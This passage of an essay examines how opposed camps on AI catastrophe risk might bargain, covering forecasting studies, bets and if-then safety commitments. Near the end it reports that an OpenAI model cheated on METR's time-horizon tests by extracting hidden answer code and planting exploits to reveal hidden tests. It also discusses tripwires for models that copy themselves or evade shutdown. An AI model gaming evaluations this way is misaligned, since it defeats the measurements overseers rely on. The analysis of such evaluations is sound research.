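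Hanson derived a test that is easier to apply in *Disagreement Is Unpredictable* (2002), which showed that people with a common prior cannot publicly anticipate the direction in which someone else will disagree with them. If the critic knows that the company's next estimate will be lower than his own, he should lower his own now. AI forecasters fail this test badly. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list of estimates of extinction risk in which LeCun is at 0 percent and Yudkowsky is above 95, and anyone can predict which of them will give the higher number next time. Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it, so if LeCun's zero is literal, no evidence can change it.

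Cowen and Hanson take such cases as a sign that the disagreement isn't honest, though they grant that Aumann's theorem needs strong assumptions. More charitably, people in the two camps may never have listened to each other long enough.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events in general. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them.

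In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked both groups for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median initial estimate was 25 percent among the worried participants and 0.10 percent among the sceptics.

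The participants read background material, argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. At the end, the median forecast was 0.12 percent among the sceptics and 20 percent among the worried. Six of the worried participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited policy responses to AI, which had become news after GPT-4's release. The lowest final forecast in the worried group was 2.4 percent, still above the sceptics' highest, 2 percent.

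The groups seem to have disagreed because they reasoned from different starting points, not because they misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. The worried participants knew, for instance, that sceptics think killing every last person would be very hard. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Eight weeks of discussion barely affected these starting points, which are close to the priors in Aumann's theorem.

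The study was small, and it recruited people because they disagreed. Still, its result is not unusual for adversarial collaborations, in which opponents agree to investigate a dispute together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34 percent reported some change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

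The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would move at least one side's forecast on the main dispute. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the best into 33 questions about events up to 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these and about an hour on each of four more fully developed questions. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers calculated the risk of catastrophe if it didn't happen.

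The study scored each crux by how much a person should expect the answer to change their own forecast, and by how much two people should expect it to reduce the gap between their forecasts. For example, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent might give a crux a 35 percent chance of happening, and would move to 28 percent if it did and to 15.7 percent if it didn't. By the study's measure, she would learn only about 2 percent as much from that crux as from being told whether the catastrophe will happen, yet it would have ranked high with the worried group.

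The crux that brought the two groups closest together concerned the same capability as the trigger in the imagined bargain. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair of participants whose result was the median of all 121 possible pairs. The sceptic, called Blake, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent, and the worried participant, Yael, put it at 22.9 percent. The two expected the answer to narrow this 22.7-percentage-point gap to about 21.5 points, a reduction of roughly 5 percent. A simple weighted average of the published figures gives about 21.7, so the true reduction may be slightly smaller.

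Resolving some cruxes would probably push the groups further apart. One was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. The median worried participant's estimate would fall to 6 percent if that happened and rise to about 32 percent if it didn't. The median sceptic's would stay at 0.1 percent either way. Both groups thought it probably wouldn't happen, so the likely result was a wider gap.

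Most of the questions run until 2030, and the institute does not appear to have announced that any has been settled. Its larger 2022 tournament provides some evidence. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated short-term progress in AI. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent chance to benchmark results that later occurred.

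Such a miss need not change a sceptic's mind about catastrophe, even if it seems to favour the worried side. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12 percent if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and at 0.10 percent if it didn't. Both groups already gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed much more about what would follow, and when. Tests before 2030 are unlikely to resolve that disagreement, because the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected it in 2450.

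### Expected disagreement

Expected disagreement is how far apart two sides expect their forecasts to be after a given piece of evidence has come in. For a crux with two possible answers,

expected gap = P(C) × gap if C happens + (1 − P(C)) × gap if C does not happen

where C is the crux and P(C) is its probability. The two sides usually get different answers, because each uses its own P(C).

In a hypothetical example, a worried person gives a crux a 50 percent chance of happening. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent if the crux happens and 10 percent if it doesn't, so her overall risk is 20 percent. A sceptic gives the crux a 10 percent chance and puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent if the crux happens and 0.01 percent if it doesn't, so his overall risk is about 0.11 percent.

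| | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap in probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 20% | 0.109% | 0.199 | 183 to 1 |
| If the crux happens | 30% | 1% | 0.290 | 30 to 1 |
| If it does not | 10% | 0.01% | 0.100 | 1,000 to 1 |

The worried person expects a gap of 0.5 × 0.290 + 0.5 × 0.100, or 0.195, so she expects the evidence to hardly reduce the disagreement. The sceptic expects a gap of 0.1 × 0.290 + 0.9 × 0.100, or 0.119, so he thinks a good part of the disagreement will probably disappear.

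They differ because a consistent person can't expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction. The worried person's 20 percent is already the average of the 30 and the 10 that she might end up with. She can expect the gap to narrow only if the sceptic becomes more worried, and she expects him to rise to only about half a percent on average. The sceptic expects her to come down to 12 percent on average. Blake and Yael show the same pattern. Using their own probabilities for the METR question, Blake expects the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to about 20.9, while Yael expects it to stay the same.

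If the crux happens, the gap in the invented case widens to 29 points, because the worried person's estimate rises by 10 points and the sceptic's by less than one. Blake and Yael would likewise end up about 30 points apart if METR found the dangerous capability. They would move closer only if METR found nothing, mainly because Yael would become less worried.

Measured as a ratio, as in the table's last column, the disagreement instead shrinks when the crux happens and grows when it doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues score their cruxes on a logarithmic scale partly because a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent can matter more than one from 15 to 18 percent. If the crux happens, the sceptic's own estimate of the risk rises about ninefold, which may be what matters for a bargain. He still thinks the worried person is wildly wrong, but he may now have reason to accept a precaution he would have refused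 before.

People may also read the same result in opposite ways. Some of the worried participants said that a positive finding by METR would make them less worried, because it would show that testing had caught the problem early. One sceptic said that models might barely have the abilities in question, and that people would respond with better safeguards. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, divides the two sides' reasoning into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A test can settle a factual premise, such as whether a model copied itself, and still leave the two sides disagreeing about what that will cause.

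A deal between the camps must therefore specify actions. Suppose the company and the critic agreed only to meet and decide on a response if a test found self-copying. By then they could disagree more than they do today, with the critic demanding a long shutdown and the company offering another round of tests. If the deal instead committed the company to stop training larger models for six months, they would only have to agree that the test had found self-copying, even if they still disagreed about the danger.

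### Bets that need somebody to be wrong

If the disagreement is likely to last, the company and the critic can keep finding terms that both expect to gain from. But, as with Spier and Prescott's litigants, those expected gains can't all be real. Two 2014 papers turn this welfare objection into tests.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, would count a trade as an improvement only if all parties want it and a single set of beliefs would make it attractive to all of them. In the last section's example, with a concession of 10, the critic gains on average only if the trigger's true probability is above 10 percent, and the company gains only if it is below 10 percent. No single probability lets both gain, so the deal fails this test. If the restriction were worth 200 to the critic and cost the company 50, both would gain at any probability between 5 and 20 percent,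 and the deal would pass.

In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong have an outside judge evaluate an outcome under every reasonable belief, meaning every weighted average of the parties' own beliefs. If the restriction is worth what it costs and the two sides spend 1 on lawyers and inspectors, they are jointly worse off by 1 whatever the odds of the trigger. That loss is a fair objection to a bet that only moves money between the two sides.

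A bet that fixes a policy is different, because the policy may do good or harm no matter who wins. Suppose a catastrophe would do society 10,000 units of harm, and a pause would do 40 units of harm but halve the risk of catastrophe. Under the forecasts in the invented case, a pause has the following value to each person.

| When the pause begins | Value to the worried person | Value to the sceptic | Cost |
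|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,000 | About 5 | 40 |
| After the crux happens | 1,500 | 50 | 40 |

The sceptic would oppose a pause today and, given his forecast, would be right to. After the crux, both would think a pause justified, and so would an outsider whose estimate lay anywhere between theirs. The two can promise now to pause at that point without either of them having to be wrong, because the promise depends only on what both would want done if the event occurred. Promising early means they don't have to negotiate in a crisis.

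The result is fragile. If the pause cost 60, the sceptic would oppose it even after the crux. He would then agree to it in advance only in exchange for a concession, and the welfare objection would apply again. He might also doubt that a pause would halve the risk.

An advance commitment can also harm people who never agreed to it. If a critic ends a campaign that would have produced a good safety law, the public bears much of the loss, even if the critic thought the exchange worthwhile. The loss from a money bet falls mostly on the loser. The objection is therefore weak against a promise to take precautions that both sides would want once the event had occurred. It is stronger when one side gives up a public protection to obtain that promise.

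### What opposed camps already share

In April 2025 two groups of writers published influential and very different accounts of the future of AI. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI systems automate AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual economic growth, as happened after earlier inventions. That November, members of both groups jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in *Asterisk*.

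According to an AI-generated abstract in a bibliography entry for Kapoor (2025), *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, both camps agree that governments should keep AI from controlling critical systems autonomously, require developers to be transparent, arrange independent audits and build the capacity to track what AI can do. They also agree that governments should prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human oversight. Both accept, the abstract adds, that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably pursue its operators' goals, so safety can't depend on training alone.

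According to the abstract, both groups also expect AI to keep failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. That is surprising from people who expect so much within a decade, and the paper itself may put it more cautiously. Their agreement on policy is easier to believe, since audits and transparency make sense whether one fears superintelligence or ordinary faults in widely used products.

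Neither group had to change its forecast. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two accounts. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims by Narayanan and Kapoor, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress is subject to strict speed limits, and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning their goals.

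According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That is more specific than most public statements about AI, but people could still argue over what counts as fairly general. The commenter doesn't mention him saying which policy he would then support.

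The shared list leaves similar gaps. Both groups oppose unmonitored self-improvement, but they could still disagree about what to do if monitors reported that AI was doing most of the research at a leading company. *AI 2027* might favor making that company stop, while Narayanan and Kapoor might think tighter control of its systems was enough. Because the two groups expect such a report at very different times, if at all, they may find it easier to agree on a response now than after it arrives.

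## What can be staked on a catastrophe

An ordinary bet on human extinction can't reward the person who predicts it, even if the two sides give it very different odds. Suppose a critic stakes $1,000, at even odds, that AI will kill everyone by 2030. He owes $1,000 if he is wrong, but neither he nor the sceptic will be alive to settle the bet if he is right. He can't gain at any odds, however sure he is, and the sceptic can safely offer him a million to one. This is the collection problem. A lesser catastrophe can cause it too, since a war or an engineered pandemic might close the banks, ruin the loser or leave the winner with little use for money.

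Only the pessimist has this problem, because in the imagined bargain the company wins if 2029 ends without a catastrophe, and it can then benefit from the end of the critic's campaign.

### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets that the world will end cannot collect if he is right, so the sceptic can pay him at the start. The worried person spends the money while he can, and pays back more if the world survives. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms of such a deal, made in early 2017 by Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as surviving if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth.

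Caplan also wins the bet if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control. He wrote that he would have taken the same odds on an end of the world from any cause, because he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

The bet works like a loan. The money doubles in 13 years, so the annual interest rate after inflation is

2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5 percent

Because Caplan finds the worry about an AI catastrophe fanciful, he regards the deal with Yudkowsky mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 percent. At higher rates, he could have doubled his money by collecting interest instead.

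Yudkowsky's side depends on p, the chance he gives to doom by 2030, and on how heavily he discounts future money. At a real discount rate of 2 percent, $200 in 2030 was worth about $155 in 2017. He has to pay only if the world survives, so he expects to gain if

100 > (1 − p) × 155

which means that p must be above roughly 35 percent. With no discounting, p would have to be above 50 percent. At a discount rate of 5.5 percent he would break even without any risk of doom, so somebody who is merely short of cash might accept the same terms.

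A bank can't collect after extinction either. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 at 2 percent above inflation, he would owe about $129 in 2030 instead of $200, so a loan would have been better than the bet whatever he thought of AI. The 35 percent threshold therefore applies only to someone without cheaper credit. Yudkowsky also had a motive unrelated to borrowing, since he asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky would strongly prefer the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's habit of winning bets.

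Caplan also has to worry about default. Even if he gives doom no chance, at a 2 percent discount rate he loses on average if there is more than a 35 percent chance that a living Yudkowsky won't pay. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's heirs only if they inherit more than $200 from him. For $100, Yudkowsky's reputation is probably enough security. For a million dollars, a lender would want collateral, and someone worried about catastrophe can't spend money that sits in escrow until 2030. A house would be better collateral, since the borrower could keep living in it.

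Caplan made a second deal of this kind with Greg Colbourn, whom he describes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) as the first person since Yudkowsky to accept. He paid Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, by the same date in 2030. Caplan's money now doubles in less than four years, a real return of roughly 20 percent a year. At a 2 percent discount rate, the bet favors Colbourn only if he puts the chance of doom above about 46 percent. Caplan argues that worried people should still think they are more likely to win than in 2017, because AI has advanced faster than most expected.

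He adds that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that anyone who took the forecast seriously would do so. The second claim doesn't follow. Irving's 50 percent has no date, and someone with such a forecast may think most of the danger lies after 2030. A few years of extra spending may also not be worth the debt to someone who already has a salary and a home. If he puts doom at 50 percent and borrows $100,000 on the 2017 terms, he comes out about $23,000 ahead on average, but has an even chance of living to owe $200,000.

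A campaign can often use money that a campaigner doesn't need. In 2024 another sceptic sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn agreed to pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. If the campaign helps to prevent a catastrophe, Colbourn will have to pay, but he would presumably welcome that outcome.

### Bets on milestones

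People can avoid the collection problem by betting on something that should happen before any catastrophe. In December 2024 Marcus made a bet of this kind with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, none of them physical. They range from things an ordinary adult can do, such as following the plot of a new film, to things that require an expert or a genius, such as writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide, and may count a task that AI could do at modest cost even if nobody has built the system.

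At those odds Brundage needed to be more than 91 percent confident of winning to expect a gain, while Marcus could expect one if he thought Brundage's chances were any lower than that. A win for Marcus would count heavily against Brundage's confidence, but not much against someone who had thought eight tasks slightly more likely than not. Both men have promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, and the result affects only the choice of charity, so they are staking their reputations more than their money.

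Marcus was ahead at the last explicit count. At the end of 2025, Marcus thought that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none. Taylor, who checks such forecasts every year, agreed in *2025 in AI predictions*, and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading test but not any four of the tasks. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, had given Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. These assessments all predate the advances of 2026.

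On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with a great deal of help from the company's model Claude. He wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Singal reported in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* (2026) that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library had declared full confidence in the proof. It still might not satisfy the judges on the discovery task, which allows "little or no human involvement". The judges will decide, but Marcus, who has an interest in the proof falling short, wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that it had needed extensive human guidance over several months.

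Marcus compared the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997, an amazing feat that didn't generalise to much else. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), compared it to a private company announcing a huge stock of uranium enriched partway to weapons grade. He expects the same methods to work on anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. If the two had bet on whether AI would help prove the hypothesis by 2030, one would now have to pay, but they would still disagree about the danger.

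The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll bet on economic growth instead. In August 2026 they and three others agreed the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. His side has staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it expects to gain if it puts the chance of winning above 20 percent. Nobody has put money in escrow. The bettors measure from the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession won't count, and they will count only humans in the population even if official statistics start to include AI systems.

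If a qualifying quarter occurs in 2030, the losers must pay then rather than in 2033. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, so the money could still do some good if the growth came before the danger. But 15 percent growth would show only that AI had transformed the economy. It could come with cheap medicine, with mass unemployment, or shortly before a loss of control.

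### The wager on metal prices

The best-known bet between opposed camps concerned natural resources. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, expected a growing population to exhaust them, while the economist Julian Simon expected human ingenuity to make them cheaper. In 1980 Simon offered to bet on the price of any raw materials Ehrlich chose. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay them the difference if the $1,000 bundle cost more in 1990, after inflation, and they would pay him if it cost less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

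Ehrlich paid but did not change his mind. He treated metal prices as a side issue, and in 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, most of them environmental. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on human welfare, not on the state of the environment. The loss did little harm to Ehrlich's standing among scientists. He won a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize in the year he paid, and Holdren later became President Obama's science adviser.

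It is also hard to find a policy that the result changed. The US government took a position close to Simon's in 1984, when it told a United Nations conference that population growth was in itself neutral, but the bet wasn't settled until 1990.

Simon was also lucky in the timing of the bet. Metal prices were high in 1980 after the inflation of the 1970s, a recession soon followed, and an international scheme that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. These events had little to do with whether population growth exhausts resources. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski reran the bet for other decades since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won a little over 60 percent of the time. Suppose metals had a 60 percent chance of getting cheaper in any one decade under Simon's theory and a 40 percent chance under Ehrlich's. Simon's win should then have made an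 undecided onlooker only 60 percent confident in his theory, and Ehrlich had some excuse for barely changing his mind.

A single deadline can mislead in the same way with AI. If a system completes its eighth task in March 2028, Brundage will lose even though he was nearly right. Several deadlines would make the result depend less on luck. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered two in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They bet that no more than one event on a list of AI milestones would occur by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at 3 to 1. Traders on a prediction market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, at one point gave the pair an 8 percent chance of winning the 2026 bet. Barnett and Besiroglu also wanted to influence policy, because they feared that alarm about imminent AI would push leaders of effective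 altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, to act hastily.

### Money, reputation and policy

| Stake | Can a worried winner collect before the harm? | Is it large enough to matter? | Does it bind anyone else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, if the sceptic pays first or an earlier milestone decides the bet | Seldom, for a company | No, apart from some heirs |
| Reputation | Only if an earlier milestone decides the bet | Sometimes, for a commentator | No |
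| Policy concession | Only if it takes effect in time to reduce the harm | It can be | Yes, if the signer has authority over others |

How much a money stake shows about a bettor's conviction depends on the bettor's wealth. Readers of Econlib (2010) argued over whether $100 meant anything to someone with Caplan's income, and one thought $1,000 at 5 to 1 would be a real signal. Andrew Ho, the largest backer of Moll's side of the growth bet, could lose $200,000, but even that is trivial beside what a six-month pause would cost a leading AI company.

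Bettors can stake their reputations more definitely by agreeing in advance on what the loser must admit. Caplan has a 20-year bet on world output with Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments. As Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the loser owes a public concession as well as money once the result is beyond doubt. But a concession by Karnofsky would not oblige anyone who shares his forecast to change a policy, just as Brundage's loss would not bind OpenAI.

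A policy concession can match the scale of the dispute because policy is what the camps are fighting over. The critic in the imagined bargain wants a pause more than he wants money, and a company's pause binds its staff and affects its customers. But the pause can benefit him only if it comes before the catastrophe. A promise to pause afterward would be worth no more to him than winning an ordinary bet on extinction. Suppose he puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent and thinks a timely pause would prevent half of those catastrophes. The company's promise reduces the risk by 12 percentage points if the trigger would come in time in eight cases out of ten, but by only 1.5 points if it would come in time in one case out of ten. With the less reliable trigger, the critic has given up his campaign for very little.

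Caplan's method of paying first also works with policy. If an AI company accepted limits on training from the start, as in Murphy's falling carbon tax, the critic would be protected even if no warning ever came. The company would have to trust him to support looser limits later if the tests found nothing.

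## Choosing the event that triggers action

A promise to pause helps the critic only if it takes effect while a pause can still do some good. In the imagined bargain, the trigger is a test showing that a model can copy itself and survive in the outside world. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop such promises in 2023, wrote two papers for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how a company might get from a test to a response. He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

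### From test to response

In an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has capability X, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, must have safeguards Y in place. He adds that if the safeguards aren't ready, the developer must delay release or further development until they are.

His main example in the Carnegie Endowment paper is a model's ability to coach a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. He suggests defining the novice as someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model would reach the threshold if its advice gave that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent.

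Nobody can run that experiment directly, but a company could ask volunteers to carry out laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, and give only some of them the model. Such trials are slow and expensive, so developers mostly start with written questions that are much easier than the real task. If a model does badly on the questions, it almost certainly can't coach a novice, and the company can stop testing. If it does well, the company needs a harder test to find out whether it can.

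In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) calls the hardest test for a capability that can be run in practice a "limit eval". If a model passes it, no practical test remains that could show that the model lacks the capability, and he thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has it. Testers can also miss an ability that a better prompt or extra tools would bring out. A company can allow for this with a buffer, by responding when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived.

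In the example, the company may then release the model only with safeguards that reliably stop a determined person from getting this kind of help, and a dedicated team tests the safeguards by trying to break them. The company must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. If it can't do both, it must not release the model or even store it. A company that may not store a model has little reason to finish training it, so the company would probably pause training at the first warning signs.

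Transformer, a publication on AI policy, calls the approach "worldview-agnostic", because someone who doubts the capability will ever appear expects to pay for little more than the tests. It also warns against waiting until the tripwire is crossed to write the law, because legislation might take another 24 months.

### Four requirements that conflict

Karnofsky wants tripwires that are tied to a plausible threat, might be crossed fairly soon, and require safeguards that take a long time to prepare. The possible damage should have a nontrivial chance of exceeding $100 billion or a substantial chance of exceeding $10 billion. His six candidates cover basic and advanced chemical and biological weapons, two kinds of cyberattack, mass persuasion, and the automation of AI research.

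These criteria identify dangers worth preparing for, but the trigger for a bargain between opposed camps must meet further conditions. Both sides must be able to observe the event, and neither should be able to manipulate the result. The event must come early enough for the response to work. The two sides must also disagree about how likely it is, because otherwise they would have nothing to bet on.

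A developer crosses Karnofsky's research tripwire when AI can do all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company for a similar cost, or when AI progress becomes dramatically faster than it was in 2022–2024. The tripwire does well on timing, because it should precede many of the capabilities that people fear most, and on disagreement, because *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* would give it very different odds. But only the company can see how much of its research AI is doing, and it can change that share by reassigning the work. The two sides could also argue for years about what "dramatically" means.

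A cyberattack by an AI that blacked out a country for a week would have the opposite strengths. Everyone would see it, and hardly anyone would fake it, but the harm would already have happened. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that the worst danger may come without such a clear warning. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, and that an AI still too weak to be dangerous may not do anything unmistakably alarming. They expect any disaster that people survive to come from a fairly weak system, which would let people blame something other than the race to build stronger ones. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, for instance, companies might say they needed to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

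An earlier trigger also has a drawback. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 3 percent chance that the danger is real, and the critic thinks there is a 30 percent chance. The developer loses 100 from a pause. The critic gains 100 if the danger is real and the pause comes in time, and otherwise gains nothing. They can choose an early test, which gives more false alarms, or a late one, which gives few but has only a 50 percent chance of catching the danger in time.

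| | Early test | Late test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of firing if the danger is real | 95%, always in time | 100%, in time in half of cases |
| Chance of firing if it is not | 20% | 1% |
| Developer's overall estimate that it fires | 22% | 4% |
| Critic's overall estimate that it fires | 43% | 31% |
| Developer's expected cost | 22 | 4 |
| Critic's expected benefit | 28.5 | 15 |
| Room for a deal | 6 | 11 |

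The early test protects the critic almost twice as well as the late one, but it leaves less room for a deal. Because the developer worries about false alarms, it wants a concession worth nearly everything the critic would gain. False alarms also bring the two sides' estimates of how likely the test is to fire closer together. The critic's estimate is nearly eight times the developer's for the late test, but only about twice the developer's for the early one.

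The two sides could recover some of the room for agreement by attaching a milder response to the early test. If that test triggered only a short hold while somebody ran a limit eval, and the hold cost the developer 10, the test's expected cost to the developer would fall from 22 to about 2. The long pause would then depend on the harder test.

### A time horizon with three values

A numerical trigger can be hard to measure, even if it seems the easiest kind to agree on. METR's widely quoted 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put exploits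 in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. If a contract had required a pause at a horizon of one working day (8 hours), all three methods would have triggered it. A threshold of one working week (40 hours) would have been met only if cheating was excluded or counted as success, and a threshold of five working weeks (200 hours) only if it was counted as success.

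| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 8 hours | 40 hours | 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | Pause | No pause | No pause |
| Discard | 71 hours | Pause | Pause | No pause |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Pause | Pause | Pause |

A contract that named METR's standard method would settle which row to use, but the estimate in that row would still be uncertain. The 95 percent interval around Sol's 11.3 hours runs from 5 to 40 hours, so a careful developer could ask for a clause that counts a reading only if the whole interval lies above the threshold. Under that clause, even the eight-hour trigger would not have fired. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also had a wide range, from 75 to 350 minutes around an estimate of 162 minutes.

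The standard method also works perversely in a contract because METR marks cheating as failure. A model that cheats more gets a lower score and so moves further from the trigger, even though a critic would probably count the cheating as a reason to pause. Counting cheating as success is no better, since finding a bug in a test doesn't show that a model could do seven weeks of honest work. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could shift the result without meaning to.

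METR considered none of the three numbers robust, but it still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this judgment partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The judgment fits the lowest figure, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. METR's judgment would therefore have given the parties to a contract a usable answer, whereas they would have argued over the number. But the critic would have had to accept a judgment that relied in part on the developer's own figures.

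### Two scores for the same model

In September 2026 a different problem arose with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship. Its best score on the ARC-AGI-3 test differed widely between harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it remembers between moves. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the test, reports a best score of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

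ARC Prize's standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The other harness, which uses features OpenAI designed, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 96.7 percent on that harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result on the standard one.

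A contract that required a pause at "90 percent on ARC-AGI-3" would have been ambiguous, because a model's score depends on the test settings. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued in July for different settings, because they match those in OpenAI's own products. Those settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

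OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer the higher score, but it would have had a reason to prefer the lower one if a contract had made 90 percent the trigger for a pause. The critic would then probably have used OpenAI's argument that a test should resemble real use. I think that argument is right for a contract about danger, because people will use the model with whatever software makes it most capable.

 

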